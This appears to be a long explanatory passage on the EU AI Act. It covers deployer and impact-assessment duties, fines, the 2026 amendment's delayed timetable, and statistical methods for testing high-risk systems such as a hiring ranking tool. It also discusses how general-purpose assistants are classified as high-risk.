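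The employer must also tell people about the tool, and Taylor Wessing describes two such duties. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. A deployer must also inform people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, and this second duty covers the applicants.

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to ask the retailer for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision, if the decision seriously affected them. The amendment postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. It is therefore doubtful that an applicant can use this right before December 2027.

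### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before they first use a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. The duty also applies to any company, such as a bank or insurer, that uses AI to score credit or price life and health insurance.

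The retailer therefore doesn't need an assessment for its ranking tool, but a government ministry that bought the same tool would. The retailer would need one for its chatbot if the chatbot began deciding which customers could pay in instalments. The duty depends on both who uses the system and what they use it for. This is partly justified, because people often have no alternative to a public authority. But an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects loses a job whether the employer is a retailer or a ministry.

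The assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system in its own work
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what specific harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a law firm's page with the text of the provision, states that the deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority on an official form and update the information if it changes. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment or one the provider has made. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the results, or the deployer to abandon a use it finds harmful. Nor does it require the deployer to consult the people affected. The recital only suggests this, whereas the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method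 requires it.

Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, set out the main elements of a template in 2024 in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, published a draft of the official template on 16 November 2026, after taking advice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights; it has not yet been finalised. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft turns the list in Article 27 into questions. A draft notice explains who must answer them and when, and how the assessment fits with the provider's duties.

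Anyone can comment on the draft form until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has asked for deployers willing to try it on one of their own systems. The final version will also become an online tool. To avoid duplicate work, the amendment lets deployers copy or refer to the relevant parts of an assessment they have made under data protection law. But an organisation that does this could be tempted to treat the exercise as a matter of privacy and give little thought to discrimination or access to a remedy.

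### Penalties

A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching most of the duties on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The amendment extended the lower limit to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

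If the retailer has a turnover of €2 billion, it could face a fine of up to €60 million for breaching Article 26. The software firm, with a turnover of €4 million, could face a fine of at most €120,000 for breaching its own duties, although its mistake could affect applicants to every employer that bought the tool.

The Act's list of duties that carry the 3% fine does not include Article 27. Member states must set penalties for any breach of the Act, so a deployer that skips the impact assessment may still face one, but the amount can differ between countries. Each country also decides to what extent it will fine public bodies, which are the main organisations covered by Article 27.

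### The new timetable

The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May 2026 as the law's adoption date, but the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, records that Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also dates the Council's approval to 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and came into force on 27 July.

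| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
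| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that placing one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same version. If the software firm lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without meeting the new requirements, and its customers are exempt from the deployer's duties too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

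The exemption existed before, but moving the start date gave providers 16 more months to qualify for it. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. A firm that replaces the underlying language model every year would probably lose the exemption soon, while one that sells a simple scoring program and leaves it unchanged could keep it indefinitely.

### Machinery and other changes

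The Commission must now write requirements into machinery law that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and some of the provider's duties, such as monitoring and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The amendment does not require the Commission to carry over the deployer's duties in Article 26, so a factory that runs an industrial press with an AI safety system will have to look for its duties in other laws, such as those on safety at work.

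Where the law on toys, lifts or medical devices already protects people at least as well, the Commission can also exempt those products from the matching requirements of the AI Act. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Manufacturers would then not have to prove the same thing twice. German industry wanted this kind of relief, and *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz thought too much regulation was holding back industrial AI.

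The amendment also changed who supervises some systems. National authorities will supervise the software firm because it built its tool on another company's model. If the laboratory sold a ranking tool based on its own model, only the AI Office would supervise that tool. Exceptions apply to regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts and certain systems supplied by the police, border authorities or financial institutions.

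Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must now request documents made under the Act through the market surveillance authority. They keep any power under other laws to ask a company directly. The amendment also weakened the duty on staff training, which used to require a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

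### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that the Act adds costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for "certain" high-risk systems. The estimate excludes what a company would spend anyway, so a company that already tests its tools carefully and keeps good records should pay less than one starting from nothing.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated much lower costs. It assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000, and that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying this another €3,000 to €7,500. It separately estimated the cost of deployers' time spent on human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These were forecasts for a draft law.

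A cost per system is higher per user when a tool has few users. If the software firm spends €40,000 and sells to 200 employers, it must recover €200 from each. A retailer that builds the same tool for itself bears the whole €40,000.

### Was the delay a mistake?

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and member states had not set up their national authorities in time. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the second matters more. Standards make compliance easier, but they are voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it meets the requirements. The Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it.

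*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, criticises the delay from the view that the AI Act demands too much. Raposo thinks most of the problems are design faults that a later date does not fix. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits healthcare may be nearly useless in policing. Too few notified bodies have the right expertise, and the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office is still unclear. A provider that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting for it in December 2027.

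Raposo also thinks the amendment did too little for innovation. It gave countries until August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Raposo considers this too little in return for accepting supervision. She argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with them, so she doesn't accept that simpler rules would be a defeat for fundamental rights.

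Civil society groups object to the delay for nearly the opposite reason. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations argue that the EU rolled back safeguards before they had begun to apply. They say the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening a law that had taken years to negotiate. In their view, "simplification" became a means of deregulation. The people with most at stake often have little power to object. Research by the EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found that AI can profoundly affect fundamental rights, especially when authorities use it to decide who receives public benefits or asylum.

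Both sides think that the Commission should have fixed the means of carrying out the Act, and The Good Lobby (2026), a civic organisation, shares Raposo's worry that the amendment may have made the rules more complicated. The two sides disagree about what should happen until those means are fixed. Raposo stresses the burden of obeying unclear rules, while the civil society groups stress the harm to people who have no rules to rely on.

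Raposo's argument is strongest for the technical requirements. Without a standard, two honest providers could reach different conclusions about what "appropriate" accuracy means, and some national authorities were not ready to settle the question. The argument is much weaker for duties that need no standard, such as the retailer's duties to tell applicants that software ranks them, keep the logs for six months and put a competent person in charge. Lawmakers could have let these duties start on time for uses that are clearly in Annex III, but they postponed the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers together.

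In the meantime, equality law, data protection law and the ban on inferring employees' emotions still give applicants some protection. But those laws mostly help someone who already suspects that something went wrong, and until December 2027 the AI Act will not require the retailer to tell applicants that it used a high-risk system.

### Model rules before use rules

The delay also meant that the rules for models could be enforced before the central rules for uses began, even though the model rules were a late and disputed addition to a law about uses. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026, when the central rules for uses should have started. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.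 Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

Practical differences help to explain the order. The model rules concern relatively few companies and have one enforcer, and a code of practice gives those companies a way to comply while there are no standards. The high-risk rules concern many thousands of providers and deployers across the economy and depend on authorities in 27 countries. Rules about uses can be fitted closely to hiring or credit, but they take far more people to run.

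For 16 months, the Commission can question the laboratory about the dangers of its language model and fine it for breaking the model rules. But no authority can yet use the AI Act's high-risk requirements to make the software firm show that its ranking tool treats applicants fairly.

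## How is an AI system tested for one particular use?

When the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the software firm will have to test its ranking tool before selling it to employers. A test for one use, unlike a test of dangerous capabilities, starts from the task the tool is meant to do. Here, the task is to rank applicants for a retailer's vacancies so that a personnel manager can decide whom to interview.

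### Metrics and thresholds

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the online text of the Act's provision on risk management, contains the main rule on testing. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is the quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool leaves out of the top 20, and a threshold is the worst acceptable result. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic", but the natural reading is that the threshold should allow for chance. For example, the provider might require 95% confidence that the tool leaves out fewer than one qualified applicant in 50.

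The firm has to choose both in advance because it could otherwise pick whichever metric made the tool look good. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing on any one metric by luck, it has about a 64% chance of passing on at least one of 20 unrelated metrics.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "appropriate" accuracy, but the law gives no numbers for it. Its *Recital 74* refers only to the intended purpose and the state of the art. The software firm therefore chooses the test and the passing score, and for a hiring tool it also judges whether the tool has passed.

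In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), "accuracy" means the system's ability to perform the task for which the provider designed it. The percentage of correct answers is only one way to measure that. For example, a developer of software that detects skin cancer may care most about missing as few cancers as possible, while a developer of software that filters job applications will probably pay special attention to disadvantages for protected groups (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026).

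Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after the sale. If the ranking tool learned from the careers of people the retailer had hired, it would have no data on how the applicants it ranked low would have done, and its early mistakes could be reinforced. The provider has to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible, so a single test on old data is not enough for these systems.

### The same detector in two settings

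Suppose a company sells software that detects cheating in exams, a high-risk use under Annex III. The software flags 95% of cheats (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of honest students (its specificity). The company tested it on 10,000 exam papers, half of them written by cheats. A university then runs it on 10,000 papers, only 100 of them written by cheats.

| | Company's test | University |
|---|---|---|
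| Papers by cheats | 5,000 | 100 |
| Cheats flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Honest students flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 90% | About 9% |
| Share of all papers judged correctly | 92.5% | About 90% |

With p for the share of papers written by cheats, the calculation is:

Share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

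The software is equally good in both columns. Its alarms are unreliable at the university because there are so many honest students that even a small error rate among them produces ten times as many false alarms as true ones. Overall accuracy barely reflects this, because software that never raised an alarm, and so caught nobody, would still score 99% at the university.

A company that declared only "90% accuracy" could satisfy a careless reading of Article 15 without telling the university that most of its accusations would be false. The company can't know how common cheating is at every university, but it can declare sensitivity and specificity separately and show what share of accusations would be false at different rates of cheating. A university with some idea of its own rate can then find the figure that applies to it.

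### How many trials are enough?

Even a well-chosen metric can mislead if the test is small. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that the ranking tool makes a certain serious mistake less than once in 1,000 applications, the firm needs about 3,000 trials without that mistake. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the mistake occurs once, the firm needs about 4,700 trials.

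The 3,000 trials provide evidence about applicants in general but little about any particular group. A tool could pass while failing far more often for applicants with a disability, if few of them were in the sample. To make the same claim about a group, the firm needs another 3,000 trials with applicants from that group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, the retailer would need 60,000 applications to get that many cases, which would take 30 years at 2,000 applications a year.

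The trials must also be independent. Three thousand slightly reworded versions of 100 applications are closer to 100 trials than to 3,000. Someone has to know the right answer for each trial, too. An engineer can see whether a lift door closed on a test dummy, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The firm would have to pay experienced recruiters to judge the applications, and their judgement may contain the bias the firm is testing for.

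### When people use the system

A system can also pass a test on its own and fail once people use it. The clearest evidence is an Oxford trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants, chosen at random, had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

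When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than participants without them. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Many participants left out important symptoms, and some did not take up the correct suggestion when the model made it. Tests that replaced the participants with simulated patients did not predict how real people would perform.

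The participants were acting out a scenario, which may have made them less careful than people who were ill. All three models date from the first half of 2024 and are now several generations old, so the percentages don't show how well current products would perform. Newer models may be better at asking for the missing symptom, but a higher score on a medical exam would not show this, because the exam doesn't test conversations with patients. Showing that a current chatbot helps the public with medical decisions would require repeating the trial with that chatbot.

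The second case concerns bias. Amsterdam developed Smart Check to select welfare applications to check for possible fraud or error. According to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city worked harder on fairness than most. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. After the developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, the difference largely disappeared on the test data.

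In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was still biased, but this time against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped the project.

Some of the change may have been chance, since dividing 1,600 applications by nationality and sex leaves small groups. The training data may also have contributed, because it came from past investigations, and the people officials chose to investigate may not resemble all applicants. Either way, the correction had worked on one set of data, but the city needed it to work on another. The pilot succeeded as a test because it kept a tool that had looked fair in development from being used to choose whom officials would investigate.

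### Sandboxes and tests in the real world

The AI Act allows trials like Amsterdam's before a system goes on sale, including in regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes that countries have until August 2027 to open. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and small mid-caps, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

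A sandbox can help with the shortage of realistic data. Under certain conditions, a developer may use personal data there that was collected for another purpose, if anonymous or artificial data would not work. *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, identifies one condition as particularly challenging. The processing must not lead to any decision that affects the people whose data is used. A city could therefore test a new fraud detector on old welfare files, but it could not act on any apparent fraud the detector found.

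The other way is to test the system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, which Article 9 allows but does not require. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to send a plan to the market surveillance authority and wait for its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow this. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more. The system's results must also be reversible, so the software firm could not use an untested ranking to make a final decision about who gets a job.

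The 2026 amendments opened this testing route to AI in products such as toys and lifts, where testing was previously governed by the products' own laws. Under Article 60a, each member state decides whether to allow such tests for AI in cars, aircraft and now machinery.

Participants must normally give free and informed consent before the test, after the provider has explained its aims and any inconvenience, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*. This protects them but makes the test less realistic. Job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, in which case their consent is not really free. If many refuse, those who remain may differ from the people the retailer will later use the tool on. The firm could reduce both problems by letting the tool rank applicants in the background while recruiters decide without seeing its results. But then it would learn nothing about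 how recruiters behave when they see the results, which was where the medical chatbots went wrong.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something a provider can check. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the next one, 31 August 2025, which the Commission set when it renewed the request on 23 June. The request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

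Only the standard on quality management is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It mainly supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have orderly procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A firm that follows the standard can show that it is well organised, but it can't yet use a harmonised standard to show that its tool is accurate enough or was tested on enough people.

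The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité listed 18 documents on AI that the joint committee writing these standards had published, and 35 more that it was working on. One of the published documents sets out the skills of a professional AI ethicist. The draft standard on risk management, the subject of Article 9, has been out for comment since May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) forecasts its publication for 30 March 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication of the cybersecurity standard for 12 January 2027.

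The quality management standard reached the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the risk management standard takes as long, providers will have it about five months before the high-risk rules start, which is not much time to design a test, collect several thousand cases and fix any problems found.

CEN and CENELEC can also publish a draft standard without a final vote if national members respond positively to it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They will address any comments in the next version. They call the procedure exceptional and temporary, and it is probably better than a third missed deadline. But providers may build their tests around a first version with known faults that the committee has already begun to correct.

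Even a complete set of standards may contain few numbers. The European Commission asked for accuracy metrics specific to certain uses only "where justified", and accepted that a standard can't always cover each intended purpose. At a minimum, the standards must offer a range of technical options for providers to choose from. The software firm will probably learn from them how to select, measure and report a metric, but it will still have to decide for itself how many qualified applicants its tool may overlook.

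### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than the provider, should decide how often an AI system may fail. Their two-stage certificate is modelled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. In the first stage, the authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must keep to it, ε. In the second, the developer uses statistical tools to show that the true failure rate is no higher than δ.

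They compare the first stage to a speed limit. Drivers who keep to the limit still have accidents, which society accepts so that people can get around. Each provider now makes a similar judgement about its own product, often without saying so. If an authority made that judgement publicly, applicants and their unions could argue about it.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system, whose camera must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. The authority would divide δ among these conditions according to how often each occurs. A condition present for 1% of driving time could have a failure rate a hundred times that of a condition that is always present and still use the same share of δ.

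The developer would then run RoMA, a tool that takes an image the system has classified correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the system would misclassify such copies. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test.

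Earlier work compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on small, 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The results differed by less than 1%, and RoMA took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. RoMA is harder to apply to language models because the scores often did not follow a bell curve when researchers added typing errors to text, and the method gives no formal guarantee unless they do. Its estimate was still close in one check, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%.

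A difference of 0.17 percentage points is negligible if the limit is one failure in 20. If the limit is one in a billion, the difference is more than a million times the limit. Levy and Perl adopt the one-in-a-billion figure for their braking example but report no measurements from a real braking system. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any set of scores between 0 and 1. To get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need:

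n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

That is over two billion billion. Even for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.5 million cases, 500 times as many as the rule of three requires. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative.

The certificate also doesn't cover fairness or any situation outside the agreed conditions, so for the ranking tool it would miss the main danger. The standards bodies have little reason to adopt RoMA soon. The Commission's request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research, and Levy and Perl note that industry has not taken up their tools. The first stage of the proposal is more useful than the second and doesn't depend on it. An authority could now set a public limit for overlooked applicants and let firms use an ordinary random sample to prove that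 they meet it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

An applicant can't learn from a system's overall failure rate whether it assessed their own application correctly. Frohnapfel and colleagues examine one reason for this, known as predictive multiplicity. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. A model might reject an applicant who would have got an interview if the firm had started training with a different random number.

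The conflict ratio measures how much models of similar accuracy disagree about a person. A developer trains a set of models, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best, and counts how many make each decision about that person. The ratio is the number of models in the minority divided by the number kept. If 120 out of 200 models would invite an applicant and 80 would not, the ratio is 0.4. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

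Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how many models are needed to find the people for whom models give conflicting predictions. On artificial data, in which they knew which cases were impossible to predict, 10,000 models trained on the same sample missed much of the conflict. A set of just 200 models, each trained on a different random selection of the data, did much better. The researchers also used COMPAS, a dataset on American defendants that developers use to predict reoffending. With 500 models, about 48% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one model. An exhaustive search that found more than two million models raised this only to 52%.

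These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because they include people for whom only one of the 500 models gives a different result. Someone whom the other 499 models would treat alike has little cause for complaint. For people with a ratio near 0.5, the result is close to a coin toss, and the researchers recommend that deployers have a person review those cases rather than rely on the system alone. They want providers to supply a tool that calculates the ratio for everyone the system judges.

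The researchers argue that this would help providers comply with the AI Act, which requires information about a system's performance for "specific persons". But the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that figures for women or older applicants are enough. The researchers also say their advice to deployers goes beyond what the law requires.

The software firm can't retrain a large language model 200 times, and it has no access to the training data. It could vary its own instructions to the model, or the examples used to train the scoring part of the tool, but that would reveal only some of the possible disagreement. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that a decision is fair. If all 200 models learned from the decisions of recruiters who disliked foreign-sounding names, they could all reject the same qualified applicant, and the conflict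 ratio would be zero.

### The cost of testing every use

The main objection to testing an AI system for one particular use is that it takes too long, costs too much and has to be repeated for each new use. The Oxford trial used three models from the first half of 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three. A laboratory can test a model once and pass the results to everyone who builds on it, whereas a trial with British patients shows little about how well a model works for recruiters in Germany.

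Testing can be expensive. Suppose a recruiter needs ten minutes to judge an application and costs the software firm €40 an hour. Judging 3,000 applications then takes 500 hours and costs €20,000. If the firm wants to be equally sure of the results for each of ten groups of applicants, it pays €200,000. That is about five times the Commission's highest estimate of what the whole Act adds to the cost of a high-risk system. A small firm might well give up or test badly.

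Supporters of testing by use can reply that the cost depends on the threshold. If the firm only has to show that a mistake affects fewer than 1% of each group, it needs 300 cases per group, and the total cost falls to €20,000. A strict limit makes sense where a mistake could kill someone. The Act requires these tests only for high-risk uses, so a tool that drafts letters does not need them.

Some test results also carry over from one setting to another. If the exam software's sensitivity and specificity are the same at a second university, that university can use its own rate of cheating to calculate how reliable the alarms are, without a new trial. It only has to check on a smaller sample that the two figures still hold, because they may differ if its students write in a second language. Similarly, every firm that builds a hiring tool could start from the laboratory's tests for bias in the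 language model. Each firm must still find out for itself how its tool behaves with its customers' applicants and recruiters.

The reply is weakest on speed. If the laboratory updates its model every few months, the software firm can't run a trial with recruiters each time. It can keep its 3,000 judged applications, run every new version on them overnight, and repeat the trial only when the results shift. This would catch many faults without a new trial, but not a change in how recruiters respond to the tool. The firm would also have to replace the applications from time to time, because a tool repeatedly adjusted to do well on the same 3,000 may not rank new ones as well.

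## What happens when a system has no single use?

The software firm can test its ranking tool because it knows what employers will do with it, but the company behind a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot doesn't know what each customer will do with its product. Customers use the same assistant to plan holidays, check contracts and write software, and some use it to rank job applicants. AI agents widen the range of uses further because they pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision and choose some of those steps themselves.

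The AI Act still requires the provider to classify a system before selling it. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, because classification depends on the purpose the provider has defined by the time of sale. This suits a ranking tool, which is built for a purpose already chosen, but customers think of most uses of an assistant after it has been sold.

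### Paragraph 12

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, whether such a system is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it in the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents. If these describe the system as "broadly applicable" to all sorts of tasks and settings and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

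A provider can keep a general assistant out of the high-risk tier by excluding the uses in Annex III, but it must state these exclusions clearly, concretely and consistently. A ban on recruitment uses in the terms of service doesn't count if the company's advertisements show a manager asking the assistant to pick the five best CVs.

Paragraph 12 therefore brings a system's abilities into a test that is otherwise about its purpose. It also makes the line between use and misuse depend on the company's documents. The draft defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into an assistant and asks for a ranking is using it as intended if the documents offer help with any task, and misusing it if they consistently rule out hiring, though the risk to the applicants is the same.

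### An employer turns an assistant to hiring

Suppose the retailer never bought the ranking tool. Instead, its personnel manager has a subscription to a general assistant, uploads 200 applications and asks for the best 20. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, somebody in this situation will be the provider of a high-risk system and have all of a provider's duties.

If the company sells its assistant as suitable for everything, the assistant was already high-risk when the retailer subscribed. The company is then the provider, and the retailer is only a deployer.

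If the company has consistently excluded hiring, Article 25 applies. It makes a deployer or another third party the provider in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk

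The manager's request seems to fit the third. The retailer would then have the same duties for the assistant as the software firm has for its ranking tool, including the conformity assessment.

A firm that used a general-purpose assistant to score job applications would know a lot about that use but very little about the assistant. It has the applications and the vacancies, it can see which applicants rank highest, and it can submit the same application under two different names and compare the scores. But it can't inspect the training data, which Article 10 of the AI Act requires to be sufficiently representative. It probably can't read the supplier's system prompt either, and the supplier may replace the underlying model without asking.

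The 2026 amendment was meant to narrow this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the original provider must now give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

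This exception and paragraph 12 work badly together for general assistants. A company can keep its assistant out of the high-risk tier only by clearly excluding high-risk uses, and that exclusion will usually also release the company from the duty to help. A narrower product doesn't have this problem, because its purpose keeps it out of the tier even if its documents never mention hiring.

| How the company presents its product | Provider when the retailer ranks applicants with it | Must the company help the retailer comply? |
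|---|---|---|
| An assistant for any task | The company | The company has the provider's duties itself |
| An assistant for any task, with hiring excluded only in the terms of service | The company | The company has the provider's duties itself |
| An assistant with hiring clearly excluded everywhere | The retailer | Probably not |
| A tool for drafting letters, with no mention of hiring | The retailer | Yes |

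The third row is defensible. The retailer ignored a clear warning, and if it can't meet a provider's duties, it should stop ranking people with a chatbot. But this deters the retailer only if it knows what its manager is doing. A manager with a private subscription may tell nobody, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out.

It is also unclear how much use counts as a change of purpose. A single upload is different from a written policy that all shop managers must follow. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on the provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are supposed to include examples.

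### Two opposite fears

Software companies fear that paragraph 12 will make nearly every assistant high-risk. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an international trade association, responded to the Commission's consultation in July 2026 with *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It argues that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. Providers often can't see or control what customers do with a general tool, so the alliance wants the customer who chooses a high-risk use to be responsible for it. It also asks for examples of contracts and documents that limit a system "consistently" enough. When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that other business groups had similar concerns about general-purpose AI.

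DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the paragraph as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and says this presumption may be difficult to avoid. Companies create part of that difficulty themselves, because many advertise general assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch on areas in Annex III.

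In the blog post *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the AI Act's Advisory Forum who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative, thinks the industry has attacked a rule that the Commission did not write. He or she points out that under paragraph 12, a system that could rank applicants is high-risk only if the company also sold it for all purposes without really excluding such uses. The company can then comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole product as high-risk, or offer a version that blocks those uses. abeldantas rejects the idea that companies can't restrict their models, since they already train them to refuse requests for help with bombs.

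Blocking is harder than that comparison suggests. A job seeker might ask which of two versions of her own CV is better, and a careers teacher might rank invented applications for a class, but neither is recruiting anyone. The model can recognise a CV but may have no information about who is asking or why. The same missing context makes requests for phishing emails hard to refuse. Still, a crude block would cause honest users little inconvenience. For example, a company could stop its assistant from ranking more than ten CVs at once, and hardly any job seeker would notice.

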